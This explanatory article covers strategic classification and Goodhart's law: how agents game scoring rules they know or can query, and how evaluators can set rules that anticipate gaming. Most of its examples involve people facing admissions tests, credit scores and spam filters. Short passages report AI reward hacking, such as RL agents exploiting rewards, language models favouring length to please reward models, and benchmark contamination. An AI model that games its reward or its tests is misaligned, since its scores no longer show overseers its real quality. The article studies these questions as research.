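# How agents game a scoring model they know or can query

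## What does it mean to game a scorer?

To game a scorer is to change a submission so that its score goes up while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same. Schools score applicants, banks score borrowers, search engines score web pages, and AI developers score the answers of models they are training. Because decisions depend on these scores, anyone who wants a good result has a reason to learn what affects the score and change those things.

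*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the problem under that name, gives the standard example. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. A school that fitted a model to its past pupils' records would find the number of books at home a useful predictor, and might start using it for admissions. But books are cheap, so parents who know that the number counts can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This raises the child's score without improving the child's prospects, and the pattern in the old records no longer holds for the new applicants.

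### The parts of the game

The school is the evaluator, the party that chooses the scorer and wants it to track true quality, which here means how well the child will do. The scorer only estimates true quality, by turning a submission into a score, a rank or an accept/reject decision. The agent is whoever or whatever changes its submission to raise its score. In the example the parents are the agent, but it can also be a publisher (an agent that writes documents and wants a search engine to rank or cite them), a company that builds AI models, or a model in training.

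Changing a submission costs something, and this manipulation cost decides most of what happens next. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, writes the agent's payoff as

$$u(x,\hat{x};f) = \text{val}(\hat{x};f) - \text{cost}(x,\hat{x})$$

where $x$ is the original submission, $\hat{x}$ the changed one and $f$ the scorer. The agent's best response is the $\hat{x}$ that makes this difference largest. If agents compete with each other, it also depends on what the others submit.

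Hardt and colleagues set acceptance at +1 and rejection at −1, so admission is worth 2 more than rejection, and a family will spend anything less than 2 to get in. Suppose the school admits households with at least 100 books, and each book costs 0.05 in the same units. A family with 70 books buys 30 more for 1.5 and gets in. A family with 50 would have to spend 2.5, so it buys none. Every family that started with 61 to 99 books ends up with exactly 100, and the school cannot tell them from the families that had 100 all along.

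Gaming a scorer can require giving up something other than money. A spammer can get past a filter by deleting the link to the malware, but then the message is useless to the spammer. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured how hard different behaviors are to manipulate, in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones and offered randomly assigned payments for changing particular habits, such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer texts. Outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming, and participants shifted their texts more than their calls. Simple quantities like the average length of a call moved more easily than complicated ones like how much that length varies. Two scorers that rely on different behaviors can therefore predict equally well on old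 data but differ a great deal in how easy they are to game.

### Gaming and improvement

Evaluators want some of the changes that raise a score. Podimata contrasts a student who switches schools to get a better class rank with one who studies more. Switching schools is gaming because it raises the score without raising true quality, while studying is improvement because it raises the score by raising true quality. This distinction doesn't depend on whether the rules allow the change or whether the agent is honest.

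The technical literature puts the same distinction in terms of features, the individual facts that a scorer reads. A feature is causal if changing it changes true quality, and a proxy if it merely tends to accompany true quality. Hours of study are causal, while unread books in an attic are a proxy. (Real cases are messier. Some children will go up to the attic and read.)

Much of the theory leaves out improvement. In the game that Hardt and colleagues define, true quality belongs to the original submission and the agent cannot change it, so every change to the submission counts as gaming by definition. This assumption is reasonable for spam but strong for school admissions, where an evaluator who treats all effort as manipulation has no reason to allow for applicants who improve by studying.

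### Who moves first

In the admissions story, the school fixes its rule and the parents then react. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The evaluator commits to a scorer before seeing any submissions. A careful evaluator first predicts how agents would respond to each scorer it might choose, then picks the one that works best given those responses. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

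With a fixed cutoff of 100 books, no family has to care what its neighbours buy. If the school instead gives its 50 places to the 50 households with the most books, each family's purchase pushes somebody else down, and the others may respond by buying more. Web search works like this, since only one page can be first. A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of definite choices from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. In better-response dynamics, agents take turns making any change that benefits them. They might reach an equilibrium this way, or they might keep overtaking each other forever. The two kinds of game also combine, as when a search engine commits to a ranking function and publishers then compete under it.

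An evaluator can also fail to use the advantage of moving first. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennessy, 2024) compares two lenders who predict repayment from a figure that borrowers can inflate at a cost. The Nash lender takes the reported figures as given and ends up with the formula that best fits the figures borrowers report in response to it. The Stackelberg lender considers what borrowers would report under each possible formula before choosing one.

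Suppose each borrower can either leave the figure alone or inflate it by one fixed amount. If the figure is only weakly related to repayment, the Stackelberg lender gives it less weight than the historical data would suggest, which keeps inflation rare. If the relation is strong, the lender gives the figure extra weight so that all borrowers inflate, then subtracts the common amount from everyone. Gamba and Hennessy found that the two lenders have similar formulas when the cost of inflating grows with the square of the amount. So the value of moving first depends heavily on what manipulation costs and what forms it can take.

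### What the agent can see

All of this assumes that agents know the scorer, but in practice their access to it varies. Podimata points out that they seldom know it fully, and that researchers have not agreed on a standard model of partial knowledge.

| Access | What the agent has | A typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | The formula, in readable form | Borrowers under Germany's new credit score |
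| Past outcomes only | Earlier submissions and what became of them | Applicants facing a secret credit score |
| Yes/no queries | Accept or reject for each trial submission | Spammers testing a filter |
| Numerical-score queries | A number for each trial submission | Developers running a benchmark; models in training |
| Full model with gradients | All the scorer's parameters, and so the direction in which any small change moves the score | Anyone who downloads an openly released ranker |

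Computer security researchers make nearly the same distinctions. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a study of attacks on classifiers, distinguishes attackers who have the full model from those who see only its numerical outputs or only its decisions.

It adds attackers who know only the training data and use it to build a substitute. Attackers who query the scorer also have a limited number of tries.

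A scorer is opaque if the evaluator does not publish its rule, and queryable if an agent can submit trial inputs and see the result. Many scorers are both.

Germany's credit agency SCHUFA has moved along this scale. Its old formula was secret, and *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenSCHUFA, a crowdsourced project that collected data donated by the public to reconstruct it. In the paper's own model, a credit applicant similarly uses friends' details and the decisions they received to estimate the scorer, then responds to that estimate. The applicant might, for example, hold several credit cards, which has nothing to do with the chance of repaying a loan.

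SCHUFA introduced a new credit score in March 2026, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* The score uses twelve criteria, down from about 250, and SCHUFA assigns each one points that consumers can add up, so a borrower can see how many points a change is worth. PwC Legal reports that a record without payment disruptions brings 264 of the maximum 999 points. Paying bills to keep those points is hardly gaming. The changeover is still partial. SCHUFA said around 25 percent of its industry-score customers were using the new score, and it expected about half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026.

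Web publishers don't fit neatly into one row of the table. They can study which pages rank well, and they can also edit a page and see where it ranks, which is a slow, noisy query that returns a position but no score. Despite this limited feedback, firms spend many millions of dollars a year altering their websites to climb the rankings, according to Björkegren and colleagues.

Gaming is easier for model developers because they can run a public benchmark as often as they like. If the test items are also public, they can end up in the training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists this as one way a benchmark score stops reflecting ability, along with selective reporting and tuning a model to its raters' preferences.

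A model in training receives a score for each of a vast number of outputs. The score often comes from a reward model, which is a learned scorer whose output serves as the training signal for another model. (A learned scorer is any scorer fitted to data, such as a neural ranker or a language-model judge.) The developer usually also has access to the reward model's gradients, although common training methods use only the score.

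### Goodhart's law

The problem in all these cases is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

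*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which a measure can fail. All four can affect a school that admits children by the number of books at home because that number has predicted success. The school selects partly for luck, such as an inherited library (regressional). The households with the most books may belong to booksellers, for whom the old pattern never held (extremal). If the school posts free books to every home, it breaks the link between books and success (causal). Parents with aims of their own may fill the attic with books (adversarial). The first two problems arise from selecting on the measure, even when no parent reacts to the rule.

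Some formal work on Goodhart's law also takes this statistical view. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. It proves that which one holds depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extreme. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to cases where the gap and the goal depend on each other.

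A game-theoretic model adds an agent with something to gain and a price to pay, and from these it derives an outcome. Goodhart helped to build one. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a public formula that predicts an outcome from several items, each of which an agent can inflate. In the simplest version, an item has weight $\beta$, and inflating it by $a$ costs the agent $ca^2/2$. The agent gains $\beta a$, so the best response is

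$$a^* = \frac{\beta}{c}$$

Agents inflate an item more when it has a larger weight and less when it is harder to inflate. A statistician who ignores this inflation predicts too high by $\beta^2/c$, where $\beta$ is the item's weight and $c$ is its cost parameter. With a weight of 2 and a cost parameter of 4, the agent inflates the item by 0.5 at a cost of 0.5, and the prediction rises by 1. Halving the weight cuts the error to a quarter.

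A statistician who foresees the inflation can subtract it from everyone's prediction, and the formula then works as well as it did on clean data. But the agents keep inflating, because anyone who stopped alone would still suffer the deduction. They all bear the cost of inflating and gain nothing from it. The correction relies on the statistician knowing this cost and on it being the same for every agent. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between agents make it impossible to remove the error completely.

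Such models can also predict who will game. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) analyses agents who face a cutoff and can choose between manipulation, which is easier but may fail, and improvement that will work. In every type of equilibrium it identifies, the agents close to the cutoff choose manipulation. Goodhart's law alone gives no reason to expect gaming near the cutoff in particular.

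An agent can game a scorer without intending to. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program towards actions that earned more. Enough repetition produces something close to a best response, or at least the best one the search found. TDWI (2026) recounts two well-known examples. A simulated boat learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race, and a robot rewarded for moving fast learned to make itself very tall and fall over.

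The same can happen with language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be long. A reward model might then learn to favour length, and training against it would yield longer answers that are no better. The researchers considered the models in their experiments too weak to manipulate a scorer actively, and warned that their results might not apply to models that could.

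## How should an evaluator score agents who know the rule?

An evaluator who expects gaming can allow for it when setting the rule. In a simple example, people's abilities are spread evenly from −5 to 5, and anyone at 0 or above is qualified. Passing a test gives everybody a benefit of 2. People can push their score above their ability, but each extra point reduces their net benefit by 1 and leaves their ability unchanged.

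With a pass mark of 0, everyone with ability between −2 and 0 finds it worth spending enough to reach the mark, so the evaluator wrongly passes 20% of the population. With a pass mark of 2, no unqualified person finds it worthwhile. Someone at −1, for example, would have to spend 3 to gain 2. Qualified people between 0 and 2 spend enough to make up the difference and pass, so the evaluator judges everyone correctly.

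The solution is to raise the passing mark by exactly as much as people are willing to inflate their scores. But qualified people who score between 0 and 2 must then inflate their scores to get a result they already deserved, and the method works only if people respond as the evaluator assumed when calculating the new mark.

### The Jury and the Contestant

Hardt and colleagues describe the general problem as a game between a Jury, which is the evaluator, and a Contestant, who stands for all the agents. The game has a population $X$ of possible submissions, a distribution $D$ giving how common each one is, and a cost $c(x,y)$ of changing $x$ into $y$. It also has a true classifier $h$, which labels each original submission +1 (qualified) or −1 (unqualified). The Jury publishes a classifier $f$. The Contestant sees $f$ and chooses a changed submission $\Delta(x)$ for every $x$. Their payoffs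 are

$$\text{Jury: } \Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))] \qquad \text{Contestant: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(\Delta(x))-c(x,\Delta(x))]$$

The Jury wants its verdict on the changed submission to be correct for the original, while the Contestant wants a favorable verdict with little effort or expense.

The best response is the same as in the book-buying example. If a rejected agent can move to a submission that $f$ would accept at a cost below 2, it moves to the one with the lowest cost. All other agents stay where they are.

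Hardt and colleagues call the highest accuracy that any published rule can reach, once agents have responded, the strategic maximum:

$$\text{OPT}_h(D,c)=\max_f \Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))]$$

The strategic maximum is 100% in the pass-mark example, but it can be much lower in other cases. If agents could fake everything without effort, they would all present whatever the Jury accepts, and the Jury could do no better than accept everyone or no one.

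A real Jury doesn't know $h$ or $D$. In the second version of the game, it knows only the cost function and sees a sample of labelled submissions from before any gaming. The aim is to find an algorithm that, with high probability, gets within a chosen margin of the strategic maximum.

### Why the cost function matters so much

Such an algorithm exists if the cost is separable, meaning that it has the form

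$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$$

Here $c_2(y)$ is the cost of the submission the agent moves to, and $c_1(x)$ is the amount subtracted for the one it starts from. Buying books fits this form, since a household with 50 books that wants 100 pays the price of 100 minus the price of 50. Hardt and colleagues also require that every agent has some free option, such as staying put.

Separable costs make the problem easy because the same accepted submission is easiest for every agent to reach. Whatever set of submissions the Jury accepts, this target is the one with the lowest $c_2$. If that lowest value is $s$, the agents who get in are those with $c_1(x)$ above $s-2$. Accepting every submission with $c_2$ of at least $s$ lets in exactly the same agents. The Jury therefore loses nothing by considering only thresholds on $c_2$, and it has just one number to choose.

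The algorithm finds that number by trial. Say the evaluator in the pass-mark example has records of four people, with abilities −3, −1, 1 and 4, and only the last two are qualified. The algorithm tries the highest score each person could reach by gaming, which adds up to 2 points. These scores are −1, 1, 3 and 5, where the last is 5 because the scale stops there. It also tries rejecting everybody. For each option, it works out who would get in after gaming and counts the mistakes. A mark of 3 lets in only the two qualified people, so the algorithm chooses it. The ideal mark is 2, so 3 is too high, but with more records the marks it tries lie closer together and the error shrinks.

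This works even if the true classifier is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn. The Jury only has to match the strategic maximum, and no published rule could exploit those complications, because agents would change their features to get around them. By the same logic, the Jury leaves out any feature that agents can change freely, however well it predicted outcomes in the old data. For example, a school would gain nothing from reading personal statements that applicants could rewrite freely.

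Now suppose that the cost is a metric, so that, like a distance, it is the same in both directions and going through a third point never lowers it. This assumption seems just as natural, but agents in different places now have different lowest-cost targets. Each submission the Jury accepts lets in its own set of neighbours, and these sets overlap. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding the best rule is then NP-hard, even if the Jury knows the true label of every member of the population. A method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which none are known.

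Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a population of agents. The puzzle, 3SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives. All distances in the population are either 1.5, which an agent will move, or 2.5, which it won't. Some agents are qualified and represent pairs of clauses. The Jury can't accept them where they are, because a huge group of unqualified agents is close enough to copy their submissions. It can admit them only by accepting certain other submissions that they can move to. Each of these represents two compatible alternatives, and accepting it also admits the unqualified agents who represent those alternatives. The Jury comes out ahead only if it can admit the qualified agents for every pair of clauses while admitting the unqualified agents for just one alternative per clause, which amounts to solving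 the puzzle.

The result concerns the worst case, and the margin of error it rules out shrinks as the population grows, so it doesn't show that an evaluator facing ordinary applicants will fail to find a decent rule. In an intermediate case, agents can choose the least costly of $k$ ways to fake, each with a separable cost. A version of the algorithm still works there, but its running time grows exponentially with $k$.

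In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) call separable costs "somewhat restrictive" and note that more recent work bases the cost on the size of the change. They also allow agents to affect one another. For example, if every parent buys books, the price of books rises. They prove that when costs grow with the square of the change, and agents affect each other in a symmetric and well-behaved way, the agents' game has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium. The evaluator can then still predict the agents' response and learn a rule that allows for it.

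### A test on review spam

Hardt and colleagues tried their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They kept the 15 of the data's 60 features that best separated spam from honest reviews, and rated roughly how burdensome it would be to change each one by one standard deviation. They gave a rating of 1 to deleting web addresses or phone numbers and to gaining followers, but only 0.1 to writing more words or using more capital letters.

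The researchers compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming. To avoid giving the algorithm an unfair advantage, they gave it inaccurate estimates of the spammers' costs. They added random noise to the estimates and mixed a squared-distance term that isn't separable into the spammers' real costs, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. They also varied how far the spammers would go to game the classifier. The algorithm beat the standard classifier even with these errors and only a small amount of gaming. A hybrid that treated the standard classifier's output as another feature that is costly to fake often did better still.

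The researchers calculated how spammers would respond in this experiment instead of observing real ones. The result therefore shows that the method tolerates wrong prices, but not that spammers behave like the Contestant.

In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues offered participants money if an app classified them as, for example, high earners. Telling participants how the scoring formula worked reduced predictive performance by 23% on average for standard formulas, but by only about 8% for formulas that included the researchers' measured manipulation costs. Anticipating manipulation therefore helped a great deal, even though participants were far from perfect at working out how to respond.

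### Who pays for the higher mark

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures the burden a rule places on qualified people. It defines the social burden as the average of the least money or effort each would have to spend to get a positive verdict, including those who would decide not to spend it.

| Pass mark | People misjudged | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
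| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.9 |

For a mark $t$ between 0 and 2, the evaluator misjudges a share $(2-t)/10$ of people and the burden is $t^2/10$. Raising the mark from 0 to 1 halves the errors and adds 0.1 to the burden. Raising it from 1 to 2 removes the other half but adds 0.3. Total spending on the test is the same at marks of 0, 1 and 2, because a band of people 2 points wide always pays an average of 1 each. The people in this band are all unqualified at a mark of 0 and all qualified at a mark of 2.

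Milli and colleagues proved that this conflict holds in general under two conditions. Appearing more likely to be qualified must take more effort, and appearing less likely must take none. Every rule is then equivalent to a cutoff on the likelihood of being qualified. The ordinary cutoff is the one that would be best if nobody gamed. Any rule that is more accurate than this cutoff after gaming also imposes a larger burden. The Stackelberg equilibrium, which most of the literature recommends, imposes the largest burden of all the cutoffs worth considering, because higher cutoffs increase the burden and are also less accurate.

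They argue that evaluators should often choose something in between, and give the example of an aid agency after a disaster. The people who need help can't go through a long process to prove it, but the agency can't ignore false claims either.

Nash equilibrium allows a wider range of marks than Stackelberg equilibrium. It requires only that the evaluator has no reason to change the mark after seeing the scores that people submit. In the example, every mark from 1 to 2 meets this condition. At a mark of 1, the people who raise their scores to reach it have abilities between −1 and 1, so half of them are qualified and the evaluator would gain nothing by rejecting the whole group.

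The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose that raising a score costs a second group 2 per point instead of 1. With the cutoff at 2, qualified members of this group with abilities between 0 and 1 would have to spend more than passing is worth, so they don't try. The evaluator wrongly rejects 10% of this group while judging everyone in the first group correctly. Milli and colleagues proved that when two groups differ only in that one faces higher costs, raising the cutoff never narrows the gap in burden between them. They proved a similar result for groups with equal costs when the qualified members of one tend to look less qualified to the evaluator.

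They illustrated this with 301,536 real American credit scores and assumed prices for raising a score by one point. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the cutoff widened the gap in burden between the two groups at every price they tried.

More recent evidence suggests that the trade-off is weaker for models with many features. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) plots accuracy against social burden for a range of models trained on real data. Burden tended to be highest at intermediate accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate models. Models with similar accuracy differed widely in burden. An evaluator choosing between trained models may therefore be able to reduce the burden without losing accuracy, which is impossible if it can only move a single cutoff up towards the Stackelberg point.

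### When the best rule isn't a pass mark

So far the best rule has always been a pass mark of some kind. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, show that this can change when people decide for themselves whether to become qualified. In their model each person chooses whether to comply with a standard, at a private cost, and the evaluator sees only a noisy signal of that choice. A person complies if

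$$\text{cost} \le r\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

where $r$ is the value of passing, TPR is the chance that someone who complies will pass, and FPR is the chance that someone who doesn't comply will pass anyway. The rule therefore affects how many people comply as well as how many the evaluator judges correctly.

Penn and Patty assume that higher signals are always stronger evidence of compliance. They proved that the best rule is a single cutoff, but that it may still run backwards, passing only people with low signals. In one of their examples, 16% of people would comply without any reward. The most accurate ordinary cutoff raises compliance to 91% and judges 85% of people correctly. The most accurate backwards cutoff lowers compliance to 7% and judges 87% correctly. People are easier to judge when nearly all of them behave the same way, and the backwards cutoff achieves this by discouraging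 compliance.

No sensible school would want such a rule, which results from making accuracy the only goal. An evaluator with that goal prefers a rejected person to be unqualified, because the rejection is then correct. Penn and Patty proved that a backwards cutoff that discourages compliance is never optimal if the evaluator prefers people to comply whatever the verdict and does not prefer wrong verdicts to right ones for both kinds of people. An evaluator who passes people only when they are likely enough to have complied meets both conditions.

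They then add a third option, cheating, which is easier than complying and produces a similar signal. For many common distributions of signals, the best rule now has either one cutoff or two. In their main example, the best single cutoff classifies 61% of people correctly, and 35% of people cheat. A rule that fails only people in a middle band of signals classifies 62% correctly and reduces cheating to 21%. Cheating falls because some people with low signals now pass without it, so there is less to gain by cheating. But it would be hard to explain to an applicant in the middle band why somebody with a worse result got in, and one percentage point of accuracy doesn't seem enough to justify that.

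### Do people respond as the theory assumes?

The theory so far assumes that agents know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly. If they do, a pass mark of 2 in the earlier example should leave nobody with a score between 0 and 2, and a fifth of the population at exactly 2. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) proved in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that perfectly informed best responders always produce a jump like this in the distribution of scores if they respond at all. They also leave an empty stretch just below the cutoff.

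Real data often show neither. In 2003, American lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for their best loans, yet the distribution in a set of credit scores from that year looks smooth, with no gap. Lenders may also have used other cutoffs and other information, which would make a gap harder to see. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant just below a rounding point has good reason to post a fake review, but an earlier study found no significant jump at those points.

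New York's high school exit exams did show jumps at the cutoff, but teachers caused them by raising pupils' marks above it while grading. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading. So the standard model can describe people who know the cutoff and fully control the score, but it does badly for pupils, who can only study or guess.

The usual repairs don't solve this. If agents differ in how hard it is for them to move, different agents move, but they still move to the same place. If agents only roughly maximise their payoff, the pile at the cutoff spreads out, but nobody stops short of it, so the gap below remains. In the Kenyan experiment, some people did stop short and others went further than they needed to, even after seeing the formula.

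Suppose that 60% of people in the pass-mark example never game. A mark of 2 wrongly rejects the honest people between 0 and 2, who are 12% of the population. A mark of 0 wrongly passes the gamers between −2 and 0, who are 8%. The evaluator should therefore leave the mark at 0. An evaluator who assumed that everybody games would set it at 2, which would cause more mistakes and impose a larger burden.

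Jagadeesan and colleagues proved a general version of this for scores with a single feature. Among all models in which agents never spend more than passing is worth and never do worse when the mark falls, the standard model leads to the highest mark and therefore the largest social burden. They also showed that if even a small share of agents never respond, an evaluator who keeps refitting the rule to new data never settles on one. They propose instead a model in which each agent responds perfectly to a slightly wrong idea of the rule, which removes the jumps and gives a lower mark.

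Some of people's errors are systematic. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, showed 100 participants the true weights of a college admissions score. They asked participants to advise a relative how to divide 10 hours between parts of an application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. When the weights were roughly equal, 21 of 27 participants found the best answer with two parts and 14 of 25 did with four. When the weights were unequal, only 5 of 24 found it with two parts and 1 of 24 with four. On average, participants gave the most important part about two hours too little when there were two parts and four hours too little when there were four.

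Ebrahimi and colleagues proved that clumsy gaming can benefit evaluators, but that it can also do harm if it causes many qualified people to fall below the cutoff.

People can now ask a language model how to raise their score. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) compared the standard best response with advice from three OpenAI models. They simulated 1,000 agents in each of five settings. The models divided each agent's effort between features without seeing the scoring formula. The table gives the average gain in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

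| Setting | Best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The language models sometimes scored higher than the best response, which weighs gains against costs, because they occasionally recommended more effort than the gain was worth. In most settings they came fairly close to it, but loans were a clear exception. For loans, the best response put most of its effort into taking out more real estate loans, which the formula rewarded even though they didn't improve the chance of repayment. GPT-5 recommended reducing debt and raising income, which is sensible advice but barely changed the score.

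Xie and colleagues conclude that the standard model approximates the average effect of such advice reasonably well but describes individuals poorly. When the scorer is linear, the standard model gives everyone the same recommendation, whereas the language models varied theirs from person to person and spread effort more evenly. This is a serious limitation for an evaluator setting a pass mark, because the number of mistakes depends on who ends up on either side of the mark, and it can differ a lot between two populations with the same average gain.

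## When does a score reward real work and when does it reward gaming?

In the pass-mark example, every point that people added to their scores was fake. Suppose instead that the test covers things worth knowing and people study for it, so the added points are real. Pass marks of 0 and 2 then both lead to correct verdicts, but a mark of 0 does more good. It gets everyone with ability between −2 and 0 to become qualified, while a mark of 2 only gets already qualified people to study. The right rule therefore depends on how people raise their scores, which the evaluator can influence by choosing what to reward.

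### Paying for one task out of several

Economists studied this problem as one of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. (In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils answers to the statewide test to get a better performance rating.)

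In the model, an agent chooses how much effort $t_i$ to put into each task, at a total cost $C(t)$. The evaluator sees a noisy measure of each effort and pays $\alpha_i$ per unit. For every task that the agent works on, the best response satisfies

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\partial C}{\partial t_i}$$

The agent adds effort to a task until the burden of doing more would outweigh the extra reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus. The agent therefore does some work on an unmeasured task, even though it earns no extra reward, and stops when further work would become a burden.

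Now suppose that the evaluator can measure only the first task. If the measure is exact, or the agent doesn't mind risk, the best rate of pay is

$$\alpha_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what one more unit of each task is worth to the evaluator, and the fraction is how much unmeasured effort an extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an hour of drilling basic skills is worth 3 to a school, an hour of teaching pupils to think is worth 4, and each hour of drilling displaces half an hour of teaching them to think. The school should then pay only 1 for an hour of drilling. If drilling made it easier to teach thinking, the fraction would be negative and the school should pay more than 3.

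If the agent cares only about total hours worked, any bonus for the measured task draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage. They used this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can better specify and check the quality of the work, so a bonus for speed is less likely to lower it.

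They also cite studies of the electronic components industry, which found that difficulty in measuring each salesperson's sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent representatives. This fits the theory, but the studies covered how firms organized their sales, not how salespeople divided their effort.

### Which kinds of effort can a score induce?

Real work and gaming often raise the same measure. A student can get a higher test mark by studying or by cheating. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models an agent who divides a fixed budget of effort among activities, each of which raises one or more features. The evaluator sees the features but not the activities.

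In their classroom example, a unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to the test mark and 2 to the homework mark. Cheating adds 3 to the test mark alone, and copying adds 3 to the homework mark alone. A student graded only on the test will cheat, and one graded only on homework will copy. But if the grade is the sum of both marks, studying adds 4 while cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies. When marks rise in proportion to effort, any grade that gives the test between a third and two thirds of the weight leads the student to study.

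Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 per hour. The student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left to raise them further, so no grading scheme that rewards better marks can make this student study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle to inducing an activity. If no mix of activities can raise every feature by at least as much as one unit of effort on that activity while taking less effort, some weighted sum of the features will get the agent to spend its whole budget on the activity. If such a mix exists, no rule will, provided that the rule never penalizes better features. So when weighted sums fail, a more complex formula won't help, and the evaluator has to measure another feature or make cheating harder.

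Combinations of activities are harder to induce than single ones. Suppose a school wants pupils to practice both speaking and writing. An hour of practicing either skill raises the mark for that skill by 3, while an hour of memorizing model answers raises both marks by 2. The school can induce either kind of practice by grading only that skill. It can't induce both together, because 45 minutes of memorizing raises the marks as much as half an hour of speaking plus half an hour of writing. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that finding the best combination a rule can induce is NP-hard in general.

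Their evaluator also knows exactly how effort turns into marks, and all students are alike. In a real class, some students are much better at cheating than others, so weights that get one student to study may not work for another. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020) lets people start with different features but assumes they all find those features equally hard to change. If the score is a weighted sum and some features are hidden, the best rule gives each visible feature its true weight and ignores the rest. This result optimistically assumes that working on a visible feature takes nothing away from the hidden ones. The rule also fails for pass marks, because only people close to the mark respond and the evaluator has to know where those people are.

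An evaluator may also prefer some real improvements to others. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) points out that diet and cholesterol drugs can both lower the risk of heart disease, but a doctor may prefer patients to change their diet. The paper finds that people who are unsure of the rule favor features that they expect to matter a lot and whose importance they are fairly certain about, which may not be the features the evaluator prefers.

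### Why past records are not enough

A teacher knows that studying builds knowledge and cheating doesn't, but other evaluators have to find out which actions produce real improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, describe a software company that favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Skilled programmers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled. The company's records may fit both explanations equally well, but its hiring rule will produce better programmers only if the second is true.

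They define the improvement that a rule $f$ induces as the average change in true quality $Y$ once people have responded:

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after}}]-\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{before}}]$$

Suppose a method could always find a scoring rule with positive improvement, or correctly report that none existed. If skill is the goal and applicants can change only their contributions, then finding a rule would mean that contributing must cause skill, and reporting that none exists would mean that skill must cause contributing. Repeating this for every linked pair of variables would reveal the direction of every cause. Past records alone generally can't reveal those directions, so no such method can rely only on them.

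The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. The evaluator can also still use experiments to find the direction of causation. Miller and colleagues say that these are not hardness results.

A rule based only on a non-causal feature can still induce improvement when changing the feature together with one of its causes takes less effort than changing it alone, so dropping every non-causal feature isn't always a safe shortcut. For example, the hiring company might score a coding test that doesn't itself make anyone skilled, and applicants might still find it easiest to prepare by becoming better programmers.

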